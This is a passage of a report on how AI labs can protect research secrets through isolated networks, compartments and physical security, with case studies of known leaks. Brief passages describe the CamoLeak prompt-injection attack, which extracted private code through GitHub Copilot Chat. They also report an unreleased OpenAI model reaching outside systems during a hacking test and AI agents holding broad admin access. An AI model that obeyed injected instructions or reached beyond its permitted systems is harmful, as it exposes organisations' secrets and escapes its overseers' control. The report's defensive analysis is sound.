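For outside software, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend reviewing each package and then fixing its version, so that a supplier's later update can't get in unnoticed. The lab can also bring material in over a one-way link, hardware that physically carries data in only one direction, so that no data can leave by the same route.

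Some things also have to leave, such as a model that is ready for release, its code, or a chart for investors. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a procedure for moving data between physically separate compartments at ISL5, and a lab could use a similar one at its outer boundary. Two people carry the data on approved media and document the transfer. They check the media and its contents before and after the transfer, and confirm that only the intended data entered the receiving system.

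These checks are good at catching a wrong or oversized file but less good at catching a secret in an approved one. A chart of test scores may be harmless, but if its caption mentions which change produced the improvement, the reviewer has to know the research well enough to recognize that as a secret.

### RAND's isolation measures at ISL4 and ISL5

The table gives the main measures from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that concern networks, buildings and equipment at the top two levels.

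| | ISL4 | Added at ISL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | No internet connection for production systems that run highly sensitive work; no Wi-Fi in secure buildings | Complete isolation for the most protected insights |
| AI coding assistants | None that send data to an outside company | No further rule |
| Remote work | Only from a few approved, fixed offices | None |
| Buildings | Radio shielding, soundproof rooms, masked windows, alarms around the site | The US government's standard for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence |
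| People on site | No personal devices in secure areas; searches on the way out | Possibly housing on or next to the site |
| Moving data | Strictly controlled transfers | Two people, approved media, and checks before and after |
| Software and hardware | Key programs that others can rebuild and compare; independent checks on hardware suppliers | Core software with a mathematical proof of correctness; different suppliers for different compartments |

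The shielding is there because computers give off faint radio signals, sounds and other traces that can reveal what they are processing. These traces are a minor worry for model weights, because they carry too little information to copy such a large file, but they may carry enough to reveal a research secret.

The rule on assistants exists because an outside AI service receives the code it helps with. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, cites Samsung, whose source code leaked through ChatGPT. A lab can instead run an assistant on its own isolated machines, but it would then have to keep the assistant from passing secrets between compartments.

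At ISL4, the lab disconnects the production systems with the most sensitive work, but staff at approved offices can still remotely access other systems that hold research insights. At ISL5, the lab ends this remote access and must follow the rules even when an exception would get a failed system running again.

The physical security rules would change daily work more than the isolated network itself would. Under the draft from Thiergart and colleagues, everyone must use the network from a secure zone with interlocking doors, no wireless equipment and, wherever safety codes allow, no windows. At least two authorised people must be present at all times, and anyone without the top internal clearance needs a continuous escort from someone who has it. Taken literally, the escort rule means a lab must either clear nearly all its researchers to the highest level or assign cleared colleagues to accompany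 the rest.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect ISL5 buildings to take years to construct and accredit. The task force wants labs to have done enough groundwork by 2028 or 2029 that they could switch to the highest level within six months of deciding to. Labs have already made some smaller moves. For example, OpenAI reportedly put some of its proprietary technology on offline computers in 2025.

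### Why a slow connection protects weights but not a training recipe

Thiergart and colleagues protect weights partly with a hardware limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. Attackers can't exceed that limit even if they take over every computer inside. The time a theft takes is the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection.

At a limit of 1 kilobyte (kB) per second, a terabyte of weights, or a billion kilobytes, would take a billion seconds, about 32 years, to leave. A training recipe of 10 kB, the amount in Dean's measure of a month's most useful secrets, would take 10 seconds. The table adds two sizes in between and a faster connection. All the sizes are illustrative.

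| What the thief wants | Size | Time at 1 kB per second | Time at 1 megabyte per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | 32 years | 12 days |
| A code store with its full history | 10 gigabytes | 116 days | 3 hours |
| A training pipeline of 50,000 lines | 2 megabytes | 33 minutes | 2 seconds |
| A training recipe | 10 kB | 10 seconds | A hundredth of a second |

The lab can't fix this by tightening the limit, because holding back the recipe for 32 years would mean letting out less than one character a day, and nobody could work with that. The leak would also be hard to detect through monitoring. A connection of 1 kB per second can carry about 86 megabytes a day, and the recipe would be about 1/8,600 of that.

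The method works for weights only because they are much bigger than anything that legitimately needs to leave, which Thiergart and colleagues state as an assumption. One of their suggestions for saving capacity is to have a powerful model inside the enclave send out only a high-level plan for an experiment, which a weaker model outside then carries out. This is sensible for protecting weights, but the plan is itself a research secret, and it leaves the enclave as a short piece of text. Its protection then depends on the outer network, which has no outside connection, and on the people who work there.

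Locked-down laptops also protect model weights better than they protect short secrets. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish propose them for researchers and outside auditors who need access to a lab's models. The laptop has no USB port or printer connection and does little except display a session running on the lab's own computers, so information can leave only as fast as a person can read it off the screen. That severely limits the theft of weights, but a 10 kB recipe is about 1,700 words, which most people can read in under ten minutes.

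Limiting a connection's speed helps protect the larger research secrets. A complete change history or several years of failed experiments might take up many gigabytes. If 10 gigabytes were leaving at 1 kB per second, the lab would have 116 days to notice.

### Breaches of isolated networks

Attackers have broken into isolated networks through suppliers, on removable media and with the help of insiders. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a count by the security company ESET of 17 families of malicious software that used USB devices to reach isolated networks over 15 years, not counting any that went undetected.

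All three routes exist because an isolated network still needs computers made elsewhere, regular deliveries of software and data, and staff, who leave at the end of the day. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo stressed how much software and hardware any organisation takes from others, and said that machine learning software was even less secure than most. A lab that isolates itself still brings that software into its network.

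Isolation still rules out many attacks, such as logging in from another continent with a stolen password. An attacker needs a person, a device or a tampered product inside the building, and usually needs another step to get the secret out. Most amateurs and criminals can't manage that, but a leading state has the people and the time.

### What isolation would cost in productivity

Yonatan Cale, a software developer who spent about six years working on an isolated network, thinks AI labs should do their engineering on isolated networks and protect their research as well as their weights. Military organisations already develop software this way. Cale agrees that it's annoying but says it's doable, and that a lab with enough money and talent could build a more comfortable version than governments have.

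One reply is that isolation is a greater burden now than it was during those six years, because programmers depend on AI tools. A lab's engineers couldn't use an outside company's coding product unless that company agreed to install it inside the network. The lab might need ten such agreements, each with its own equipment and upkeep. Engineers would also face smaller problems, since much software documentation is hard to download in searchable form and some programs don't work without an internet connection.

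AI labs can cope with losing online coding tools better than most companies, because they make some of the best coding models. A good model inside the network can answer many of the questions that a programmer would otherwise look up online. Viggh and Tsagaratos already recommend isolated AI systems for defence and research laboratories. Working offline is a bigger problem for the other tools engineers use, and for a lab whose own tools are worse than a competitor's.

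Cale argues that labs can reduce the burden of these measures by starting early. If a lab starts now and staff object to losing remote work, it can let them keep working from home while it tries out a small secure office near where they live. If it waits until a theft looks imminent, the security team will have no time to experiment and will ban remote work.

*Things I’d suggest to an AI lab CISO*, addressed to a company's chief information security officer, gives Cale's examples of preparation that would hardly slow anyone down:

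- The lab can install extra network cables in the building and leave them unused.
- With the staff's consent, it can record which websites they rely on and look for replacements. It could download Wikipedia, for instance, or buy some employees a separate computer for social media.
- It can build a trial version of a secure tool, let engineers complain about it, and improve it while they go back to their old way of working.

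The last of these is probably the most useful, since it would show where the time goes before the lab commits to anything. Cale assumes that the security team is limited more by attention than by money and can hand most of the projects to others. These are only preparations, though, and they give a lab little protection if it never takes the final step.

Isolating work can also make recruitment harder. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would rather join a startup than move to rural North Dakota for a secret project. Nevo replied that the highest security level would not require a whole organisation to work in secure rooms, because most work at a lab doesn't require direct access to the full weights.

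That reply works for weights, but much less well for research secrets, which most researchers handle every day. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues themselves expect security and productivity to conflict more sharply for insights, since protecting them means restricting ordinary conversations and documents. Their experts disagreed strongly about whether the most expensive measures were worthwhile. Most people on both sides accepted that strong security was needed and would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether a particular lab's secrets were worth that much.

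Nobody in this debate offers a measurement of how much secure rooms reduce productivity. Volkov and colleagues ask whether a secure room would cut an auditor's productivity by 20 percent, a factor of 2 or a factor of 10, and leave the question for later work. That range is wide enough that the answer could determine whether secure rooms are worth using.

Suppose a lab is six months ahead of its rival, and a complete theft would wipe out that lead. If isolation lowers the lab's output by 20 percent, the lab loses 2.4 months of progress in a year. That is 40 percent of the lead, so on this measure isolation is worthwhile only if it lowers the yearly chance of a complete theft by at least 40 percentage points. If output halves, the lab loses six months, and isolation breaks even only if theft is certain without it and impossible with it. If output falls by a factor of 10, the lab loses 10.8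 months, which is worse than a complete theft.

This arithmetic is illustrative and leaves out a good deal. Progress also depends on computing power, which isolation might not reduce, so the true loss could be smaller. A government might care more about what a hostile state would do with the secrets than about one company's lead. A lab could also put only its most valuable projects on an isolated network. Most staff could then work as before, but the lab would have to decide who belongs inside and what they may tell the rest.

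## How can a lab limit who knows what?

Even inside an isolated network, a lab has to decide what its researchers may tell each other. Intelligence agencies and weapons programmes limit this by dividing information into compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartmentalisation as the central principle for protecting research secrets, and their experts strongly agreed on it despite disagreeing about much else.

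Compartments limit how much a thief gets from one break-in. They also reduce the number of employees who know enough to rebuild the lab's best work somewhere else.

### Where to draw the boundaries

A lab could separate knowledge of new model designs from knowledge of how training data is prepared, or early prototypes from the code that serves customers. It could also separate plans from finished work, and techniques with a dangerous use from general ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues offer these as examples and leave the choice to each lab. They suggest tighter limits on who knows about techniques that would work in many other models or stay useful for a long time.

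Smaller compartments limit how much a single leak can reveal, but researchers more often need information from outside their own compartment. For example, the best mix of training data may depend on the training method, so separating the data team from the training team splits one research problem between people who can't freely share what they know.

### Dr. Chen's question

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use an imaginary company to show how compartments work at each insight security level. Its training team has a recipe that reaches a given level of ability with much less computing than rivals need. Dr. Chen works on the data team, which is deciding what data to prioritise next. She needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the makeup of the training data. In each version below, an attacker controls her work account.

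With no protection, Dr. Chen asks a colleague over Slack, a commercial chat service. The colleague pastes the whole recipe, with its settings and the analysis behind them, into a channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. The attacker gets all of it, and could have got it from the account of anyone in the channel. The company keeps no log, so it can't tell how many copies exist. ISL1 adds secure logins and encrypted, logged messages. But any employee can still open any team's files, so the attacker can use her account to get the recipe and every other team's work.

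At ISL2, the company shares sensitive research only with the teams that need it. Dr. Chen's request goes through her manager to the head of the training team, who sends a summary of how efficiency varies with the data. The attacker gets the summary and the data team's own files, but not the recipe. This protection relies only on habit and good judgement, so a team leader in a hurry might forward the whole document.

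ISL3 turns the habit into a formal system. The training team's compartment is now called ALPINE and the data team's is called SUMMIT, because neither name reveals anything about the work. The list that matches codewords to projects is also secret. Staff sign a separate confidentiality agreement for each compartment, and software checks an approved list before it opens a file. An ALPINE researcher writes a summary that leaves out the recipe's techniques and settings, and the compartment's owner authorises its transfer through a logged channel. Because ALPINE has never sent anything to SUMMIT, the monitoring software raises an alert. The attacker again gets the summary and SUMMIT's own files. The attacker would probably set off another alert by using Dr. Chen's account to request material from one compartment after another.

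At ISL4, each compartment has its own encryption keys. Two authorised people in ALPINE must approve the request, and the company re-encrypts the summary with SUMMIT's keys before Dr. Chen receives it. Her copy carries a unique hidden marker. If she uses the summary in a new document, the operating system applies the same export restrictions to that document. An attacker who takes over every SUMMIT server still can't read ALPINE's files.

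A marker in a file can identify the source of a leak, but not if the thief retypes the contents. A "canary trap" can survive retyping because the lab changes the secret itself, giving people slightly different versions, such as a recipe with one setting changed, and watching for one to appear outside. The drawback in research is that some people will be working from a wrong setting.

At ISL5, the two teams work in separate buildings, and nobody in the most sensitive compartments can belong to two at once. Dr. Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE. Her request goes through administrators who may see its destination but not its technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people carry it over on approved media. The compartments buy equipment from different suppliers, so that one tampered product is less likely to compromise both. To get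 the recipe, the attacker needs a separate operation against ALPINE, such as recruiting someone who works there.

From ISL2 upwards, her account yields much the same material: one summary and the data team's own secrets. The higher levels make it harder to get from there to the recipe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that an attacker who controlled all of SUMMIT at the top two levels would learn nothing about ALPINE. That is slightly too strong, because the summary is in SUMMIT, and a rival might find it useful to know which data makes an efficient recipe work. Summaries also reveal more as they accumulate. If Dr. Chen asks about a different mix of data each month, after a year she has twelve points on a curve that nobody meant to share with her.

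### How much a shorter list helps

Restricting the full recipe to fewer people also reduces the chance that one of them leaks it. If each person independently has a chance *p* of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak among *n* people is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table uses an illustrative *p* of 0.1 percent.

| People with full access | Chance of at least one leak in a year | Over five years |
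|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 99% |
| 200 | 18% | 63% |
| 50 | 5% | 22% |

The result depends heavily on the assumed share of informants among people with access. If that share is 1 percent, as Dean assumed for 2026, a group of 50 has about a 40 percent chance of including at least one informant.

Most labs can't run on 50 researchers, but they can divide 1,000 into 20 compartments of 50. The chance of a leak somewhere in the company each year is still 63 percent, because 1,000 people each know a secret, but each leak exposes only one compartment. On average, the lab loses about 5 percent of its compartments a year, while an open lab has a 63 percent chance of losing everything.

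Real leaks aren't independent, though. Colleagues work for the same managers and hear the same bad news, so a leadership crisis or a round of layoffs can make many of them careless or angry at once. Suppose each person's yearly chance of leaking is 0.05 percent in nine years out of ten and 0.55 percent in the tenth, a crisis year. The average is still 0.1 percent, and the yearly chance of at least one leak among 1,000 people falls from 63 to about 45 percent. But the crisis year brings five or six leaks on average, from about five of the 20 compartments. A thief who collects from several compartments can start to put the whole recipe back together.

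Shared equipment creates a similar problem. If every compartment uses the same chat server, and an attacker has a 5 percent chance of breaking into it each year, restricting a secret to 50 people leaves a total risk of about 10 percent. Shortening the list further cannot bring the risk below 5 percent. This is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want labs at ISL4 to reduce or eliminate the databases and services that their most sensitive compartments share.

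The calculation also assumes that leaks are random accidents, whereas a spy agency chooses its targets. Suppose an agency can make ten serious recruitment attempts a year, each with a 1 percent chance of success. It then has about a 10 percent chance of at least one success whether 1,000 people know the secret or only 50, provided it can find out who they are. Hiding who belongs to a compartment, as in Dr. Chen's last case, may therefore help more against spies than shortening the list. A short list is more useful against careless talk, and gives the security team fewer people to vet and watch.

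Some security measures give more people access. At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compulsory holidays and regular rotation for people with extensive access, because a replacement may notice misuse that the usual person was hiding, but each replacement also gets that access.

### OpenAI's "information tenting"

In July 2025, the *Financial Times*, citing unnamed people close to OpenAI, reported that the company had begun to divide up its research through a system called "information tenting". Staff could learn about a project only after the company had "read them in", or given them access. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) describes the tents as keeping teams' code, data and conversations separate.

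OpenAI used the system for its reasoning model o1, codenamed Strawberry. According to McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, only people cleared for the project could discuss it in shared parts of the office. Reuters still saw an internal document and described Strawberry in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released the first version of o1. But Reuters also reported that how Strawberry worked was a closely guarded secret even within the company, so the tent may have protected the method better than the project's existence.

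The other changes were closer to the isolation measures at RAND's upper levels. OpenAI put some of its technology on offline computers and required fingerprint scans to enter certain areas. Its internal systems could connect to the internet only with explicit approval, a policy known as "deny by default". The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* says this policy was meant to protect model weights.

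According to McKay, the changes began in the summer of 2024 and sped up after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which tenting does nothing to stop. OpenAI denied that a particular breach had prompted the changes. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* quotes a spokesperson saying the company was investing heavily in security and privacy as it sought to lead the industry.

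Staff found the first version hard to work with. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the *Financial Times*. SiliconANGLE reports that the tents slowed development and made it harder for teams to work together. Over time, OpenAI gave more people access to only what they needed, which suggests that the first boundaries had given some people too much access and others too little. The published accounts all rely on the *Financial Times*'s anonymous sources, and none gives a figure for the time the company lost.

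### What the labs have said since

OpenAI announced further restrictions in August 2026, this time because one of its own unreleased models had reached outside systems during an internal test of the model's hacking abilities. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company was tightening network access and permissions across its research systems.

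In the October 2026 version of its safety roadmap, Anthropic (2026) sets a target of January 2027 for moving towards much closer monitoring, which it calls "eyes on everything". It wants to keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders.

Such records could help a lab catch an employee who was quietly collecting material from several compartments. They could also put the information that compartments keep apart in one place. A lab can reduce this danger by recording who opened which file without copying its contents. But a monitoring system can detect a secret typed into a chat message only by reading the message, which gives the system and its administrators access to every compartment.

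Anthropic has also begun to test how much strict security would reduce its researchers' productivity. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of earlier versions of the roadmap, shows that in February the company proposed a small mock-up of a highly secure research environment. By May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. In October, Anthropic reported that it had built prototypes and was running work in them to measure the lost productivity, although it had put less effort into physical security. The update gives no figure for the loss.

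Google's public commitments focus on protecting the trained model. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* set security levels for model weights, but not for limiting who knows which research secrets.

### How an AI assistant can cross compartments

Suppose Dr. Chen's company gives all its engineers a coding assistant that can search all of its code. She asks the assistant for a faster way to load training data, and it finds a suitable function in ALPINE and includes it in its answer. The access-control software allows the search because the assistant has permission to read ALPINE, but nothing checks whether Dr. Chen does. Security engineers call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone gets a program with more permissions than they have to fetch something they can't access themselves.

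This can happen without Dr. Chen or the assistant's designers meaning any harm. An attacker who takes over her account can do the same thing deliberately, and a request for help with code looks like ordinary work.

The lab can fix this search problem by giving the assistant the same permissions as whoever is asking. Leaks are much harder to prevent if the lab trained the assistant on all its code, because the model may then reproduce parts of ALPINE's work from its weights, without opening a file that the software could block. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that labs review any use of sensitive research as training data and keep the resulting model inside the same security boundary as the research. A lab with 20 compartments could then need 20 assistants, each trained on the shared code and the code from one compartment. They would cost more to maintain than a single assistant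 trained on everything, and each could draw on less of the lab's work.

Outsiders may be able to use an assistant's permissions too. In 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called CamoLeak on GitHub Copilot Chat, a widely used coding assistant. It relied on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI model will read. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the attack could extract source code and passwords from a victim's private repositories. CamoLeak targeted a commercial product and leaked secrets outside an organisation rather than between compartments within it, but the weakness was similar because the assistant could read material that the attacker could not.

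The risk grows when an AI system can act as well as answer questions. An agent that plans and runs experiments may need to read code, start programs and move results between systems, so its permissions are often broader than any one researcher's. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), AI agents gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's internal research systems in 2026. In a statement carried by the Office of Rep. Lieu, a member of the US Congress, OpenAI has since said that it monitors its Astra model for risky actions whenever the model works as an agent, including during training and evaluation.

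A lab that restricts what its human researchers can read should also give each AI agent its own entry on the access lists. Otherwise, it could limit a compartment to 50 people while several hundred agents can read the same files.

### What compartments cost research

Compartments also prevent useful conversations. A lab of 1,000 people has 499,500 possible pairs. If the lab divides them into 20 compartments of 50, only 24,500 of those pairs, about 5 percent, can talk freely about their work. Research wouldn't slow by 95 percent, because most of the other pairs would have had nothing to say to each other, but nobody knows in advance which of them would have had a good idea.

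Dr. Chen knew what to ask because she was already aware that ALPINE had an efficient recipe and suspected that its efficiency depended on the data. A researcher who didn't know the recipe existed would never send the request, and the training team might not realise that a strange result in its experiments could solve a problem for the data team. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that keeping people to a single compartment is particularly hard in AI research, which often combines ideas from several areas.

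The best-known historical example of restricting knowledge is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. It employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, and most of them did not know what they were helping to make. General Leslie Groves, who directed it, wrote in his 1962 memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, that "each man should know everything he needed to know to do his job" and nothing else. He thought this rule made the project more efficient as well as more secure, because it kept people to their own tasks.

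Groves had a point about routine work. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, young women with no training in physics adjusted the controls of machines that separated uranium, without knowing what the machines were for. Kenneth Nichols, the army engineer who oversaw the plant, later described a production contest in which these operators beat a group of scientists.

The rule worked less well when people had to use their judgement. In a 1975 talk, *Los Alamos from Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman described a group of young soldiers who ran calculating machines at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. Nobody had told them what the numbers meant, and they had finished three problems in nine months. After J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, got permission to explain the work to them, they began inventing better methods and finished nine problems in three months.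 Feynman had also just taken over the group, so the change of management may account for part of the ninefold increase in speed.

Secrecy could also be dangerous. Feynman recalled that another physicist, Emilio Segrè, visited Oak Ridge and found workers storing uranium in a way that risked an accidental chain reaction. The workers didn't know that uranium is dangerous in smaller amounts when it is dissolved in water, because the army had decided they didn't need to know how a bomb worked. The people who wrote the access rules didn't understand the physics well enough to see who needed to know it. An AI lab could make the same mistake if its security staff decide which researchers need a result.

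Several scientists objected to the rules. Edward Condon resigned as associate director of Los Alamos in 1943, after only a few weeks, and gave the security policy as a main reason. Leo Szilard, who had helped to start the American bomb effort, argued after the war that compartments had delayed the bomb because nobody could combine the facts held in different ones. Szilard and Groves could both point to examples, but neither could compare the project with one run under different rules. An AI lab may find it harder than Groves did to impose such rules, since a researcher who dislikes them can leave for a competitor.

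As a compromise, Oppenheimer kept Los Alamos closed to outsiders but relatively open within. Scientists there could attend a weekly colloquium on the laboratory's main problems, despite Groves's misgivings. An AI lab could similarly use a few large compartments for exploratory research, where it is hard to predict which ideas will combine usefully, and smaller ones for finished methods that only a few engineers need to run.

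The openness at Los Alamos also helped spies. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, two physicists there, gave the Soviet Union information about the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the American design. Stricter compartments would have limited what the two learned about other groups' work. But Fuchs worked on implosion, the method of setting off the plutonium bomb by squeezing its core, so even the smallest compartment for it would have included him.

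Fuchs had worked on uranium separation before moving to Los Alamos, and he passed on secrets from that work too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for transfers at ISL5. These give a researcher's old secrets time to go out of date, but the researcher still remembers them.

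## Which known leaks would isolation have stopped?

Few thefts of AI research secrets have become public. The best documented ended in a conviction, another became public only when a newspaper reported it a year later, and the most recent is alleged in a criminal charge from October 2026. The thieves and their routes differ, so the cases are a useful but small test of offline archives, isolated networks and compartments. Any conclusion about what a defence would have done is an inference.

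### Linwei Ding and Google's data-centre designs

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019 and worked on the software that runs the company's AI data centres, where thousands of linked chips act as one supercomputer. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began uploading confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued until 2 May 2023. He copied material from internal documents into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them.

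Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The trade secrets among them covered Google's own AI chips, the machines it builds around another company's graphics chips, its custom network card, and the software that makes them work together. So Ding took designs for the machines that train models, but the indictment doesn't list the training recipes.

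During the same period he was finding other work. In June 2022, a young Beijing technology company called Rongshu offered him a job as chief technology officer. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, which later told investors that it would replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform.

The indictment charged Ding with seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. On 29 January 2026 a San Francisco jury found him guilty of all fourteen, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the seven theft counts but threw out the seven for espionage, because the evidence did not prove, as that charge requires, that Ding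 intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

The judge's main difficulty was that Ding had finished the charged copying by spring 2023, while most of the evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from that autumn. According to Courthouse News, Chhabria said at a hearing before the ruling that it was very hard to infer Ding's intent in April from what he did in September or October.

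On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. The sentence also includes two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). The Justice Department has appealed to have the espionage counts reinstated (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026), and Ding has appealed his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

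The courts have therefore found that Ding stole the documents, but not that he did it for China. The Wire China, which followed the trial, reported that prosecutors offered no evidence that he forwarded the files to anyone. In October 2026 the US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies, accusing Zhisuan of having knowingly taken part in the theft or benefited from it. China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation.

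### Why Google took 19 months to notice

Google's systems recorded the copying as it happened. A member of Google's security team testified that its upload monitor checked uploads for details such as a document's author or the internal folder it came from, and that pasting the text into Notes removed them. The court also heard that the software tracking uploads and downloads recorded six million events a day. If each of Ding's files counted as one event, they made up about one in 1.7 million events over the period.

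Google did catch a later batch of 66 files, which Ding uploaded in early December 2023 while he was in China. When an investigator called, Ding said he wasn't looking for another job. He signed a statement that he had deleted all the confidential material he held, and the investigator closed the case. Meanwhile an intern was scanning Ding's badge at the office to make it look as though he was there. Google had an automatic alert for a login from one place and a badge scan in another, but according to The Wire China the company failed to flag the mismatch.

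Ding was exposed when someone outside Google reported, in late December, a presentation he had given to investors in Beijing. Google then searched his activity history and found the earlier uploads. Ding had already resigned and had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January. The FBI searched his home on 6 January.

### What each defence would have done about Ding

An isolated network would have stopped Ding from stealing the files the way he did, because his laptop could not have reached a personal cloud account. He could still have memorised pages and written them down at home. At one page per working day, 14,000 pages would have taken about 56 years, and even the 2,425 pages that prosecutors said contained trade secrets would have taken nearly ten. But a thief limited to one page a day would choose the pages carefully, so isolation would have reduced the volume of the theft far more than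 its value, especially if Ding could also photograph his screen.

An offline archive would probably have done little to stop Ding, because much of the material described systems that Google was still using. He had also taken notes since his first day, so when Google retired a design document, his laptop might well have held a copy already. A search for stray copies would have had to include every engineer's private notes.

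Google already had something close to a compartment. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, only employees whose duties related to the subject could open the documents containing these secrets, and Ding was one of them. Two days after he resigned, he tried to open internal documents and was denied access to some of them, so the limits worked where they applied.

Smaller compartments might have kept a few of the seven categories from him. His job included software for graphics chips, and it isn't obvious why he needed the specifications of a component in Google's network card. But he also worked on Google's own chips, and somebody who makes thousands of machines run together needs to know much about each part. Any compartment that let him do his job would also have given him access to much of what he stole.

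The files' usefulness to a competitor is disputed. An expert witness for the defence thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild the system, or even parts of it, from the 105 documents that prosecutors called trade secrets.

### The 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's staff forum

In early 2023 an intruder got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work. The *New York Times* made the breach public in 2024, and ITPro covered its findings in *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*. The intruder took details about the design of the company's AI technologies, but reportedly no training data, algorithms, results or customer data.

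OpenAI told its staff and board about the breach that April, but not the public, on the grounds that no customer or partner data was involved and that the intruder seemed to be an individual with no government ties. Some employees, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, worried that a state such as China could have got in just as easily. OpenAI had not confirmed the breach when ITPro reported it, and ITPro didn't explain how the intruder got in. There is much less evidence than in Ding's case, which produced court filings and sworn testimony.

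The claim that no algorithms leaked may mean only that the intruder didn't reach the code. That wouldn't rule out a leaked method, because a forum message can describe one as simple as gradient clipping without including any code.

Putting the forum on an isolated network would have kept the intruder out, assuming the attack came over the internet. But a staff forum is one of the last things a lab would want to isolate, because people in every department use it, often from home or on a phone. A lab that isolated its code and training cluster but left its forum online would still have lost whatever this intruder read.

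If the forum had kept only the past three months of messages online, the intruder could not have read years of older discussion. The intruder would still have seen the recent messages, which are usually worth the most to a close competitor.

Compartments might have limited the damage, depending on how the attacker got in. Someone using one employee's password would have seen only the discussions open to that employee, but someone who had taken over the forum's server could have bypassed its access lists and read everything, unless each compartment encrypted its messages with its own key. RAND's team recommends separate keys only at its fourth level of protection and above, yet the suspected attacker in this case was one person acting alone.

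### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Somebody had hidden it in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port on the back of a television. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the company worked out that the device had been there for about two days and that its contents were encrypted.

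On 9 October the authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice charged him with using, or trying to use, a device "to intercept oral communications". The charge is for eavesdropping, so prosecutors don't need to prove that he obtained a trade secret or acted for a government.

According to the criminal complaint, meetings in the room often covered proprietary research, product plans and the company's technical progress. The complaint also cites camera footage of Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to take part in meetings there. At the time of the arrest, it was unclear whether the recorder had captured anything (Al-Monitor, *Saudi employee arrested for allegedly bugging OpenAI office*, 2026). OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that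 anyone had stolen customer data (Pandey, *Saudi OpenAI Employee Arrested After Hidden Recording Device Allegedly Found*, 2026). That statement doesn't settle whether any research secrets got out.

Prosecutors have since alleged that a Saudi military official bought the business-class tickets on which Alfozan's wife and infant son left for Saudi Arabia in October, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026), which also reported that Alfozan had been in contact with the Saudi royal family. A court ordered him to stay in custody after prosecutors cited his "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*.

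The reported allegations do not say that the Saudi government ordered the recording, which is different from buying plane tickets for a suspect's family. All of this, including the claim that Alfozan planted the device, is still only alleged.

Isolating the company's computers would not have stopped the recorder, because executives who discuss an experiment aloud reveal the same things whether or not it ran on an isolated network. The building rules that RAND pairs with isolation would have been more useful, since they ban personal devices from secure areas and require searches on the way out. A guard might have found the recorder when someone tried to carry it out, though a device small enough to hide behind a television is also easy to hide in clothing. Soundproof walls would not have helped, because the microphone was already in the room.

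An offline archive would not have helped here, because the target was what people were saying that week. The suspect was already outthe compartment, and the rule about who could attend the meetings apparently worked, but the recorder got around it. To protect a conversation, a lab has to control the room as strictly as it controls who attends, by locking it between meetings and regularly checking the equipment inside.

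OpenAI was better placed than Google in one respect, because a hidden recorder is an object that staff can find, and they found this one in about two days. Ding copied Google's documents and left the originals in place, so there was no missing document for Google to notice.

### Code that gets out by mistake

Source code can also leak without anyone stealing it. In one documented case, code leaked through ChatGPT from Samsung, which is mainly an electronics company. An isolated network would have prevented that leak.

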